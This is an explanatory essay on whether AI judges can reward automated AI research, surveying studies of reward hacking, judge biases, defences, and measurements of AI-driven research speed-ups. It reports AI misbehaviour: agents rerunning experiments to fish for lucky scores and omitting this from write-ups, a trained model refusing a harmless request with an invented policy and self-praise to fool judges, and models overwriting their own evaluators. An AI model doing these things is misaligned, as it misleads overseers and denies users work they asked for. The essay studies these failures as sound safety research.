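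Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. More computing power didn't raise Codex's average score, which was 4.26 with eight faster processors and 4.50 with a single slower one. The models date from early 2026, so newer agents may do better.

### What the code and logs change

The reviewers also changed in the second kind of review, so access to the code may not be what lowered the scores. Codex gave the 117 papers an average score of 2.89, while Kimi Code gave the same papers an average of 5.69. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, all three agents would have scored higher with code and logs than without.

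Comparing different kinds of research avoids this problem because the same reviewers scored both kinds, so their strictness cancels out. Five of the areas needed only CPUs, and the other eight needed a GPU.

| | Ordinary processor (45 papers) | Graphics processor (72 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Underpowered experiments | 40% | 56% |
| Average score from the paper alone | 4.72 | 4.97 |
| Average score with code and logs | 4.33 | 4.06 |

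The paper-only reviewer preferred the group with weaker experiments, while the reviewers with code and logs preferred the other. The differences are only about a quarter of a point, but Zhang and colleagues have a plausible explanation: in established fields like computer vision, agents can produce polished papers with familiar comparisons, but the experiments are harder to run correctly.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested this more directly in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They looked for methodological flaws in the work of two automated research systems, including a version of The AI Scientist. A language model that read only the final papers detected these flaws with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the logs and code.

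Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, even when their results on the training or validation data were weak. This is the same problem as reporting the luckiest of many reruns. The reported number can match the saved results exactly, so a judge needs the record of discarded experiments, not just the paper, to detect the selection.

For reinforcement learning, this could reverse which attempts get rewarded. Suppose one attempt runs a careful experiment and finds a small gain, while another invents a large gain and describes it well. A judge that reads only the papers will probably score the second higher, and GRPO will then make fabrication more likely. A judge that finds no run that produced the large gain can give that attempt the lower score. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a Kimi Code paper on privacy scored 5.30 when judged from the paper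 alone, but all three reviewers who could see the files gave it zero.

But access to a paper's files doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice a problem. The compiler paper that claimed 87 test programs still averaged 5.33 from the reviewers with access, well above the overall average of about 4.2. A paper on data cleaning also averaged 5.33, though it closely resembled an earlier study that it didn't cite or compare against. The reviewers had instructions to search for earlier work, and they couldn't have learned about this study from the code.

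*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes to reduce the influence of the write-up even further. Authors would submit code, data and a short list of claims. The conference's AI system would run the experiments, match each claim to the evidence and write the description that reviewers read. This would make it harder to win reviewers over with polished prose, and it would catch numbers that the code doesn't produce. But rerunning the computer vision paper's program would only generate more made-up results around the same averages, so the proposal also has the system check what the code does.

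## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect judge?

A judge that overrates fabricated results does more harm in training than in reviewing conference papers, because training leads the model to produce more of whatever the judge overrates.

### Noise and bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

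$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the attempt's true quality. The bias $B$ is error that depends on some feature of the attempt, such as confident prose. The noise $\epsilon$ is random error that would differ if the judge scored the same attempt again. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as training in which the average bias grows while the average true quality doesn't.

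Averaging repeated scores of one attempt, as in Faraday's training, reduces the noise but doesn't change $r_{\text{true}} + B$. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) similarly proves that averaging over more attempts during training makes the updates less noisy but doesn't remove a systematic error in the reward.

Suppose a score is the sum of quality, bias and noise, which vary independently along bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If an attempt scores 0.3 above average, each of the three contributes about 0.1 of that on average. Averaging many scores of the same attempt removes the noise, but if the averaged score is still 0.3 above average, about 0.15 of that comes from bias. Noise does little lasting damage because no behaviour reliably produces it, whereas a behaviour that triggers the bias earns extra reward every time, so training strengthens it.

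Models can learn despite a lot of noise in their rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. This flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability $p$, the average training signal is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. At $p = 0.2$, the signal is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction. The model's score on new problems stayed within about 1 point of the 89 it reached with correct rewards, and at $p = 0.3$ it was about 2 points lower.

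Bias can do far more damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained models to do long sums with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then improved less than it should have. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the code's output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct checker. The checker's error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes, because a rare error can become common once the model learns to trigger it.

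### When fabrication pays

Suppose a model can either run an honest experiment or invent a result. An invented result scores 0.9 if the judge misses the fabrication and 0 if the judge catches it. If the judge misses a share $m$ of fabrications, inventing results earns $0.9m$ on average. This beats honest work that earns $h$ on average when

$$m > \frac{h}{0.9}$$

| Average score for honest work | Fabrication pays if the judge misses more than |
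|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 11% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a judge must be most reliable on the hardest problems. A judge that catches 80% of fabrications is good enough when honest work earns 0.3 or 0.5, but fabrication becomes the better strategy when honest work earns only 0.1.

Judges may be least reliable on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Such rejections also lower the reward for honest work. If honest work should average 0.1 but the judge gives half of it zero, the average falls to 0.05, and fabrication earns more than honesty if it succeeds more than 6% of the time. In another study they cite, where models could tamper with the program that scored them, models learned to hack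 most readily when honest work was rarely rewarded.

A developer could punish fabrication more harshly. If a caught fabrication scores −1 instead of 0, the threshold for the hardest problems rises from 11% to 58%. But harsher penalties also make false accusations more damaging. If the judge wrongly gives −1 to 10% of honest attempts, honest work that would have averaged 0.1 averages −0.01, and the model would score higher by submitting nothing.

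### Which errors spread

Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge to see how quickly a model would find them. The judge gave a bonus for a feature unrelated to quality, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight runs the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between updates 68 and 478. The model found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because ordinary learning made that feature more common. This suggests that a research model will first learn tricks that look like good research, such as adding more baselines or discussing limitations at greater length.

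Models also exploit biases that nobody planted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a rubric. They regularly compared its verdicts with those of three stronger models. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. GPT-4o-mini often passed a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, or credited a claim that the answer implied but didn't state. On an outside medical benchmark, the trained model's score peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. This pattern, in which the judge's score keeps rising while real quality falls, is called over-optimisation.

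With a much better judge, the share of credits given wrongly stayed between 15% and 21%. But judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so the trained model wrote longer answers with more claims and more factual errors. A better judge applies a rubric more accurately but can't supply criteria that the rubric leaves out.

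A judge's mistaken rejections can also affect how a model answers new questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". Among the model's answers to the 750 training questions, only 12 correctly named the capital of a former state, and a strict judge rejected 11 of them. After training, the model was given new questions and refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. It hadn't forgotten most of them. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

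Using several judges did not help, because they were all uncertain about the same thing. When trained against a majority vote of five, the two models still refused questions about 85% and 95% of these capitals. By contrast, when a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model mostly memorised that answer rather than generalising from it.

If research judges work the same way, a judge's mild doubt about an unusual kind of experiment could teach a model to avoid such experiments entirely, and its average score might not reveal the loss. Wrongly accepting one claim would matter much less than accepting a habit, such as leaving out failed runs. However, Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers, and an attempt to extend the result to a different task was inconclusive.

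### The controlled study of reasoning judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to fool in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a strong model, as the "gold-standard" judge. It scored answers to ordinary chatbot requests from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores. Some of the smaller models gave a score immediately, while others also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training another model, and the gold judge assessed the results.

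The models trained on judges that didn't reason all reached nearly the maximum reward, but their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the decline. Penalising the model for moving far from its starting point did not prevent it, and neither did giving the judge rubrics written by the gold judge.

The judges that reasoned seemed to work much better. Models trained on them scored increasingly well with the gold judge, improving slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 updates. But when asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change to succeed, a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused, citing the platform's policy. It then wrote a marker to make the answer look finished, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and made up a policy banning the request. Liu and colleagues checked about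 100 of the model's answers and found that it used this strategy consistently.

The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On a creative writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 judged, the Llama model beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

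The small judges had copied the gold judge so well that they apparently copied its weaknesses too. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning, the gold judge's scores fell, as they had with the non-reasoning judges. A rising score from a stronger judge is therefore weak evidence of improvement, especially if the training judge learned from it, so someone also has to read the outputs. Research judges that rerun code have better evidence than these judges had, but they still read notes and write-ups by the model they are scoring.

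### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Developers usually choose a judge by testing its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues' results show that this test can fail to predict what happens in training. Their 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had an agreement of 0.90 with the gold judge, where 1 is perfect, but the model trained against it got poor gold scores. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had a lower agreement, 0.86, but training against it produced the Llama model that fooled the gold judge.

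*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared judges that marked each rubric criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. When the judge was gpt-oss-20b, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings where the paper measured accuracy. Yet models trained on the ratings did better than models trained on the verdicts in seven of eight comparisons. With a weaker judge, they did better in only three of eight.

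The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties, which give GRPO no training signal. A slightly less accurate judge can therefore provide more signal if it gives different scores to attempts that a true-or-false judge scores the same. The gains were small, and some were within the variation between repeated runs.

The judge's accuracy still matters. When Zhang and colleagues had the judge assess all the criteria in one call instead of separately, it usually became less accurate, and the trained models did worse in 10 of 16 comparisons. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) tested 12 judge-model pairs and found that models hacked the more accurate judges less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a judge with a more accurate one less than a quarter its size.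 They used a simple classifier to read the smaller judge's verdicts from its internal state instead of asking it to write them. The model trained with the smaller judge scored 0.643, and the one trained with the larger judge scored 0.594. However, the smaller judge also gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, which may explain part of its advantage.

A benchmark measures a judge on answers from models that haven't been trained against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. A more useful test would repeatedly measure the judge's errors on the model's attempts during training.

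### Which remedies work

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. None of the seven trained a model to do research.

**Hidden and changing rubrics.** Mahmoud and colleagues never showed their model the rubrics during training, but it still learned to exploit them from the scores alone. Changing the rubric helps somewhat. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each update, using the same selection for every attempt in a group. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from a stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed at each update. The method requires almost nothing extra, but it only slows the decline, and the same judge still makes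 mistakes on the remaining criteria.

Writing better criteria may help more. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that simple rubrics written by a model lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the better of two answers from 55.6% to 42.9%. They split broad criteria into narrower ones, removed those that favoured a weaker model's answers, and gave less weight to overlapping ones. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, and models trained with the revised rubrics also improved on two outside benchmarks.

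**Adversarial critics.** A critic can look for the flaw most likely to matter instead of checking everything. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a critic pick out one claim that was probably false in a biography written by another model. An outside program checked the claim against Wikipedia. The critic was rewarded if the claim was false and the writer was rewarded if it wasn't, so the critic kept adapting to the writer's mistakes. The share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%, slightly more than when a program checked every fact, with less than a fifth as many checks. The design is promising for research, where a critic could pick which experiment to rerun. But it depends on the outside check, because if another language model decided whether the critic was right, the critic and the writer could both learn to fool it.

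Running code gives a judge evidence that the write-up can't change, and Luo and colleagues' judge detected flaws far better with logs and code than without. But the tools need protection. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts. In another study, securing the environment cut exploits of tool-using graders from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success. A research judge should therefore run the code on a clean machine that the model can't modify.

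**Fresh held-out tests.** A trusted test can supply some of the rewards or tell a developer when to stop training. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker to supply some of the rewards. Using it at every tenth update let the model recover from the milder biases, but preventing collapse required it at every second update. That would be far too expensive if each check meant a full replication. Stopping early needs fewer tests, and it would have avoided the medical model's decline after update 200. But a test becomes less reliable if developers keep choosing models by their scores on it, much as the agents in the weak-to-strong study overfitted to theirs. The test should also rely on measurements or human experts where possible, since Liu and colleagues' model fooled a judge it had not encountered before.

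**Retraining the judge.** A developer can collect attempts that fooled the judge, correct their scores and train the judge on them. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut a judge's wrong acceptances during training from an average of 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses that occurred without it. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. The judge therefore has to be retrained for as long as the model is being trained, and each round needs a reliable way to identify bad attempts. This is easier for an idea that someone can test, as Lin and colleagues did with real experiments, than for one whose value takes years to emerge.

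The case for tools and outside checks is strongest because they add information the model can't easily fake. Changing the rubric and adding more judges take fewer resources, but they don't remove errors that the judges share.

### Judging the whole attempt afterwards

A judge that reviews a whole rollout with hindsight might be harder to game than a fixed metric, because it can assess how the agent got its score as well as the score itself. For example, the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study tried many random seeds and used the scoring service to work out hidden labels. Both tricks leave traces in a log, so a judge could penalise them even if nobody had thought to forbid them.

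But a judge that reads the whole record can also be misled by what the model writes in it. A false note in the log saying that the experiment was valid might change a judge's score, even though it doesn't change a measured loss. Notes of this kind helped Liu and colleagues' Llama model persuade two strong judges. A long record also gives a model more places to hide a problem.

The evidence doesn't show whether a judge of whole rollouts or a fixed metric is harder to game. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers have audited the graders of long agent tasks but haven't studied how those graders' errors affect training. Faraday's training shows that a model can learn from a judge of whole rollouts, but it includes no comparison with a fixed metric.

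Using both a metric and a judge is probably safer than using either alone. A developer could use the measured score as the reward only when the judge finds no cheating in the record. If the metric and the judge each miss 20% of fabrications independently, only 4% get past both. That is below the 11% at which fabrication becomes worthwhile for the model on the hardest problems in the earlier example. If both miss the same fabrications, 20% still get through, so the judge should check things the metric doesn't measure, such as how many runs the model discarded.

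## Is the lack of a judge what holds automated AI research back?

Training against an accurate, hard-to-fool research judge would produce a good AI researcher only if the skill carried over from practice tasks to real research and nothing else stood in the way, such as a shortage of processors for experiments. Two results from autumn 2026 bear on this, though they seem at first to conflict. When the research institute Epoch AI gave AI agents a complete research problem, the agents made almost no progress. A month later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

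### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The technique from that paper was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had to think of a technique, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and keep going until they beat a strong existing baseline or gave up. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

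Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and counted only the part of the method that was in scope, the figure fell to 15%. If SDPO raised a score from 50 to 60, this part of Sol's method would raise it to 51.5. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to.

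Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably seen the answer, the SDPO paper, in training. In a separate experiment, it gave Fable 5 the paper's full text.

| Model | Knew about SDPO? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Fable 5 | No | No gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably, from training | The highest score, using a partial copy of SDPO, but still below the paper's |
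| Fable 5.1 | Probably, from training | Tried SDPO, then dropped it after several failed experiments |
| Fable 5 | Yes, it had the paper | Still below the paper's score |

The write-ups were also misleading. When Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs in search of a lucky score. Both noted in their logs that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns at all. Both write-ups explained the models' new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on.

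### What a judge could have trained

A judge could help most directly with the reporting, because the logs contained the evidence of the reruns. But honest work achieved almost nothing on InnovationEval, which makes it close to the worst case for encouraging honesty. In such a case, a judge may have to catch about nine in ten fabrications before honest work gets a higher average reward than fabrication. Luo and colleagues' judge detected flaws with only 74% accuracy even when it had the logs and code, which suggests that current judges would miss too many fabrications.

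Poor execution was a separate problem. Giving the agents the paper supplied a good idea but didn't close the gap, so even a perfect judge of ideas would not have been enough here.

Developers can use a judge to train execution when someone already knows the answer, as Falck and colleagues did with replication. Their rubrics gave credit for rerunning an experiment when the curves looked wrong, which is relevant to Fable 5.1 dropping SDPO. But InnovationEval tasks are much larger. Falck and colleagues used 80 attempts per update, and at 3,000 GPU-hours per InnovationEval attempt, a single update would take 240,000 GPU-hours. A developer would have to train on much smaller tasks and hope that the skill carries over. Each of Faraday's training attempts used a seventh of a GPU for an hour, so an InnovationEval attempt uses roughly 21,000 times as much GPU time. Even Faraday's full-scale tests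 used at most 64 GPU-hours each.

Training a model to come up with ideas is harder because it must already propose good ones occasionally. Lin and colleagues trained a model to propose better changes to an existing recipe, but SDPO is a new method. It's also a demanding comparison because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded. Many human teams given 3,000 GPU-hours and no idea to start from would also have found nothing worth publishing, so the agents' failure to match one good paper doesn't show that they are worse than a typical researcher. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

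A second test had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agents' papers and, according to R&D World, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers may have preferred their own approaches, and two projects is a small sample, but a second model running in different agent software failed in the same ways.

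The agents misjudged what counts as publishable, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs, and were bad at backing out of dead ends. They also lost track of their resources and drifted from their instructions. Most of these are failures of judgement during the work. An agent that can't tell its project is going badly literally lacks a judge, and it couldn't work out from a reward at the end of six days when it should have changed course.

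### Twice the pace with people still in charge

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied research inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

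| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old pace instead of twice the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, though it thinks factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025.

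Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also involves tasks with clear answers. Still, the estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who considers AI research fairly easy to verify, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

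A small experiment suggests the same. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script using a randomly assigned AI system. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This task also had a clear measure, since scoring it only requires timing the script.

The two autumn results are consistent because people played different roles in them. InnovationEval's agents worked alone, while Anthropic's researchers choose the projects, notice suspicious results and decide what goes into the next model. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Published automated judges aren't good enough to replace the researchers' judgments either. So AI can speed up research a great deal without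 a reliable automated judge, as long as people do the judging.

### How much more labour it takes

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the amount of work researchers do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires algorithms to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

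Finding better algorithms takes both labour $L$ and compute for experiments $C$. If the two matter equally, a simple model is

$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

If $C$ stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Each further improvement is also harder to find, so Cotra thinks AI may now have to multiply labour by about ten to sustain the pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally.

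In the model, a judge that only doubled AI researchers' output would raise the rate of discovery by 41%. But a judge that predicts which experiments are worth running also makes each GPU-hour more productive. If it doubled the value of both labour and compute, the rate of discovery would double. A judge might therefore be most useful for saving compute.

### Compute, waiting and scale

It's unclear when a shortage of compute will start to slow automated research. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute, because labour produced it without hitting a limit, but it doesn't rule out a limit further on. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill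 of Epoch AI think the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and want experiments to settle it.

Compute matters less in small projects, but it matters a great deal near the scale of real model development. When Zhang and colleagues gave the coding agent Codex faster processors, its papers didn't improve. But OpenRSI, a project that turns open model-building efforts into tests for agents, lists a pre-training task that takes 18,432 H100-hours per run and a post-training task that takes 20,864. Fixed checks score both tasks, so neither needs a judge. But one update of the model based on 80 attempts at the pre-training task would use almost 1.5 million H100-hours.

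More processors also don't help with experiments that have to wait for one another. The economist Philip Trammell argues, in a report summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), that limits on doing AI research in parallel could delay runaway progress or even prevent it. If a project needs ten week-long experiments, each designed using the last one's result, it takes ten weeks however many agents work on it. A judge could save time by predicting some of the results, but errors accumulate. Wen, Si and colleagues reached 77% accuracy on pairs of methods. At that accuracy, ten independent predictions would all be right only about 7% of the time, so researchers would still have to run the experiments that matter most.

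Small experiments can also mislead, because some methods help little on small models and a lot on large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. Someone who tested it only at the small scale could easily mistake its benefit for noise.

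Davidson thinks this matters little to whether AI progress could reinforce itself without more computing power. Suppose a company trains a model with $3\times10^{25}$ operations and finds that last year's methods would have needed $10^{26}$ to match it. The new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests the same methods at last year's scale of $10^{25}$ and finds that the old ones would have needed $2.5\times10^{25}$, the gain is 2.5 times, which is still large. The two figures are close because this year's scale is only three times last year's.

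That reassurance doesn't extend to training on hour-long tasks, where the gap in scale is thousands of times wider. A model that practises on tiny experiments will learn which methods help tiny models, and those methods may not help large ones. There was a hint of this problem in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, where a method that had worked well on small models produced a gain too small to distinguish from noise at production scale. A judge trained on small experiments would make the same mistakes. Training it on results from many scales might help, but a few companies own most of the records of large training runs.

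### Many attempts, few new ideas

Agents also tend to try the same things. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of long AI research tasks, 111 of 252 solutions added several established techniques to a standard approach. Only three counted as novel after a manual review, while 16 exploited shortcuts in the evaluation.

Small improvements still add up, as Greenblatt argued. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares AI systems' contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun, which gave speed-ups of about 1.2% and 0.9%, with Muon, a training algorithm that gave 21%. Matching Muon would take about 20 gains of 1%, which a company with thousands of agents could feasibly find.

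Rewarding originality would not obviously help. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) measured how different each solution was from the same agent's earlier ones. Over successive attempts, performance rose and this novelty fell, for both people and AI, but the two were not reliably associated. Training on scores can reduce variety further, as it did when Si and colleagues' model settled on two simple changes. Starting agents in different directions helped in the weak-to-strong study, and that requires no judge. But someone still has to separate the three new approaches from the 16 loopholes, which the measured scores alone couldn't do.

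### Research cut off from the world

An automated research programme with enough compute and plenty of ideas might still improve at the wrong things. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems doing research in an isolated data centre would mostly get better at their own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

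Reed argues that models get good at what they practise, but that for most jobs, the text they learn from describes the work without recording how anyone did it. The internet has plenty of advice on negotiating but few complete records of negotiations and how they ended. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. Simulations don't solve the problem either, because AI researchers would have to score success at tasks they don't understand, and because some of the information doesn't exist until real customers make choices. Reed concludes that companies can get this information only by deploying AI throughout the economy.

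Reed also considers whether the isolated researchers could build a system that learns on the job and picks up everything else after leaving the data centre. He doubts it, because they would need a varied set of real problems to tell whether one learning method is better than another. He argues that tests drift away from real use, and cites SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software fixes, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept.

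METR's estimate doesn't refute this. Its main measure is built from benchmarks, and Reed would expect benchmark scores to rise quickly. METR also says their link to wider real-world ability is uncertain.

The best reply is that AI research is one of Reed's own exceptions. He accepts that models can learn programming from text, because in programming the text is the work. Much of AI research is similar. Whether a new recipe trains a model faster depends on what happens in the data centre, not on customers' preferences. AI companies also aren't isolated, since their staff use the models for daily work and paying customers complain when a model fails. So Reed gives good reasons to doubt that isolated research would produce an AI that is excellent at medicine or management, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI can automate AI research.

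His argument applies more strongly to research judges. Lin and colleagues' predictor, for example, needed results from new experiments to stay useful. A judge of research questions would also need new outcomes, which take years to arrive.

### Where a judge is the constraint

| Stage of research | Is a judge the main constraint? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Yes | Results come too late to train on, and agents misjudge what is worth publishing |
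| Thinking of a method | Partly | A judge can rank proposals, but agents produce too few different ones |
| Writing and debugging code | No | Agents already do this well, and running the code shows many of the errors |
| Running small experiments | No | The measured result can be the reward |
| Steering a long project | Yes | A final score doesn't show when the agent should have persisted or changed course |
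| Testing at full scale | No | Checks exist, but compute limits their use; a good predictor would save some runs |
| Reporting the results | Yes | Agents inflate their claims, and a judge with the logs could catch much of it |

The conclusion about steering long projects is the least certain, because longer practice tasks with frequent measurements might also teach that skill. Du and colleagues got large gains on 12-hour attempts with this approach.

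The stages that need a judge will also matter more as the others get faster. Suppose choosing questions, steering projects and checking results take people 10% of a project's time, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The project then takes 19% of its original time, and people's judgement accounts for more than half of that. Even if everything else took no time at all, the project would still take 10% of its original time. If everything else stayed ten times as fast and a reliable judge halved the time people spend, the project would take 14%.

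## How well can judges score alignment research?

Choosing questions and drawing conclusions are two of the stages of research that most need a judge. They matter a great deal in alignment research because a model can pass every available test and still be unsafe. The share of the field that an automated judge could score depends on how much of it researchers can check with experiments.

### Carlsmith's division

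In the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by the tools people have for evaluating it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A measured score | Lowering a model's rate of reward hacking |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes proofs | Working out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour |
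| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out how a future AI might become dangerous |

This distinction depends on how people can check the work, not how much thought it takes. Relativity was a major conceptual leap, but it counts as normal science because it made predictions that astronomers could test.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, because people have a good record of judging work in fields like physics and biology. Their record in philosophy and futurism is much weaker, and disagreements there can last indefinitely. Alignment research can't easily avoid that kind of work. To show that a new model is safe, for example, a company has to combine many experimental results into one estimate of risk, and it can't safely test that estimate before relying on it.

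Carlsmith hopes developers can automate the empirical work first and use it to help automate the rest. Large numbers of automated researchers could test which methods help people spot flawed arguments, or study models' internals for signs that the models are being misleading. People could then judge a piece of conceptual research partly by how the AI produced it, much as they trust a colleague's analysis partly because they know the colleague is honest. The AI would only have to match the best human experts, and judging work at that level is easier than judging superhuman work.

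### Ten measurable failures

The first step of this plan already works on some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to fix ten known failures, one at a time. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, write the code and train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and another AI read their code to enforce this.

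For each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to perfect performance that training closed:

$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}$$

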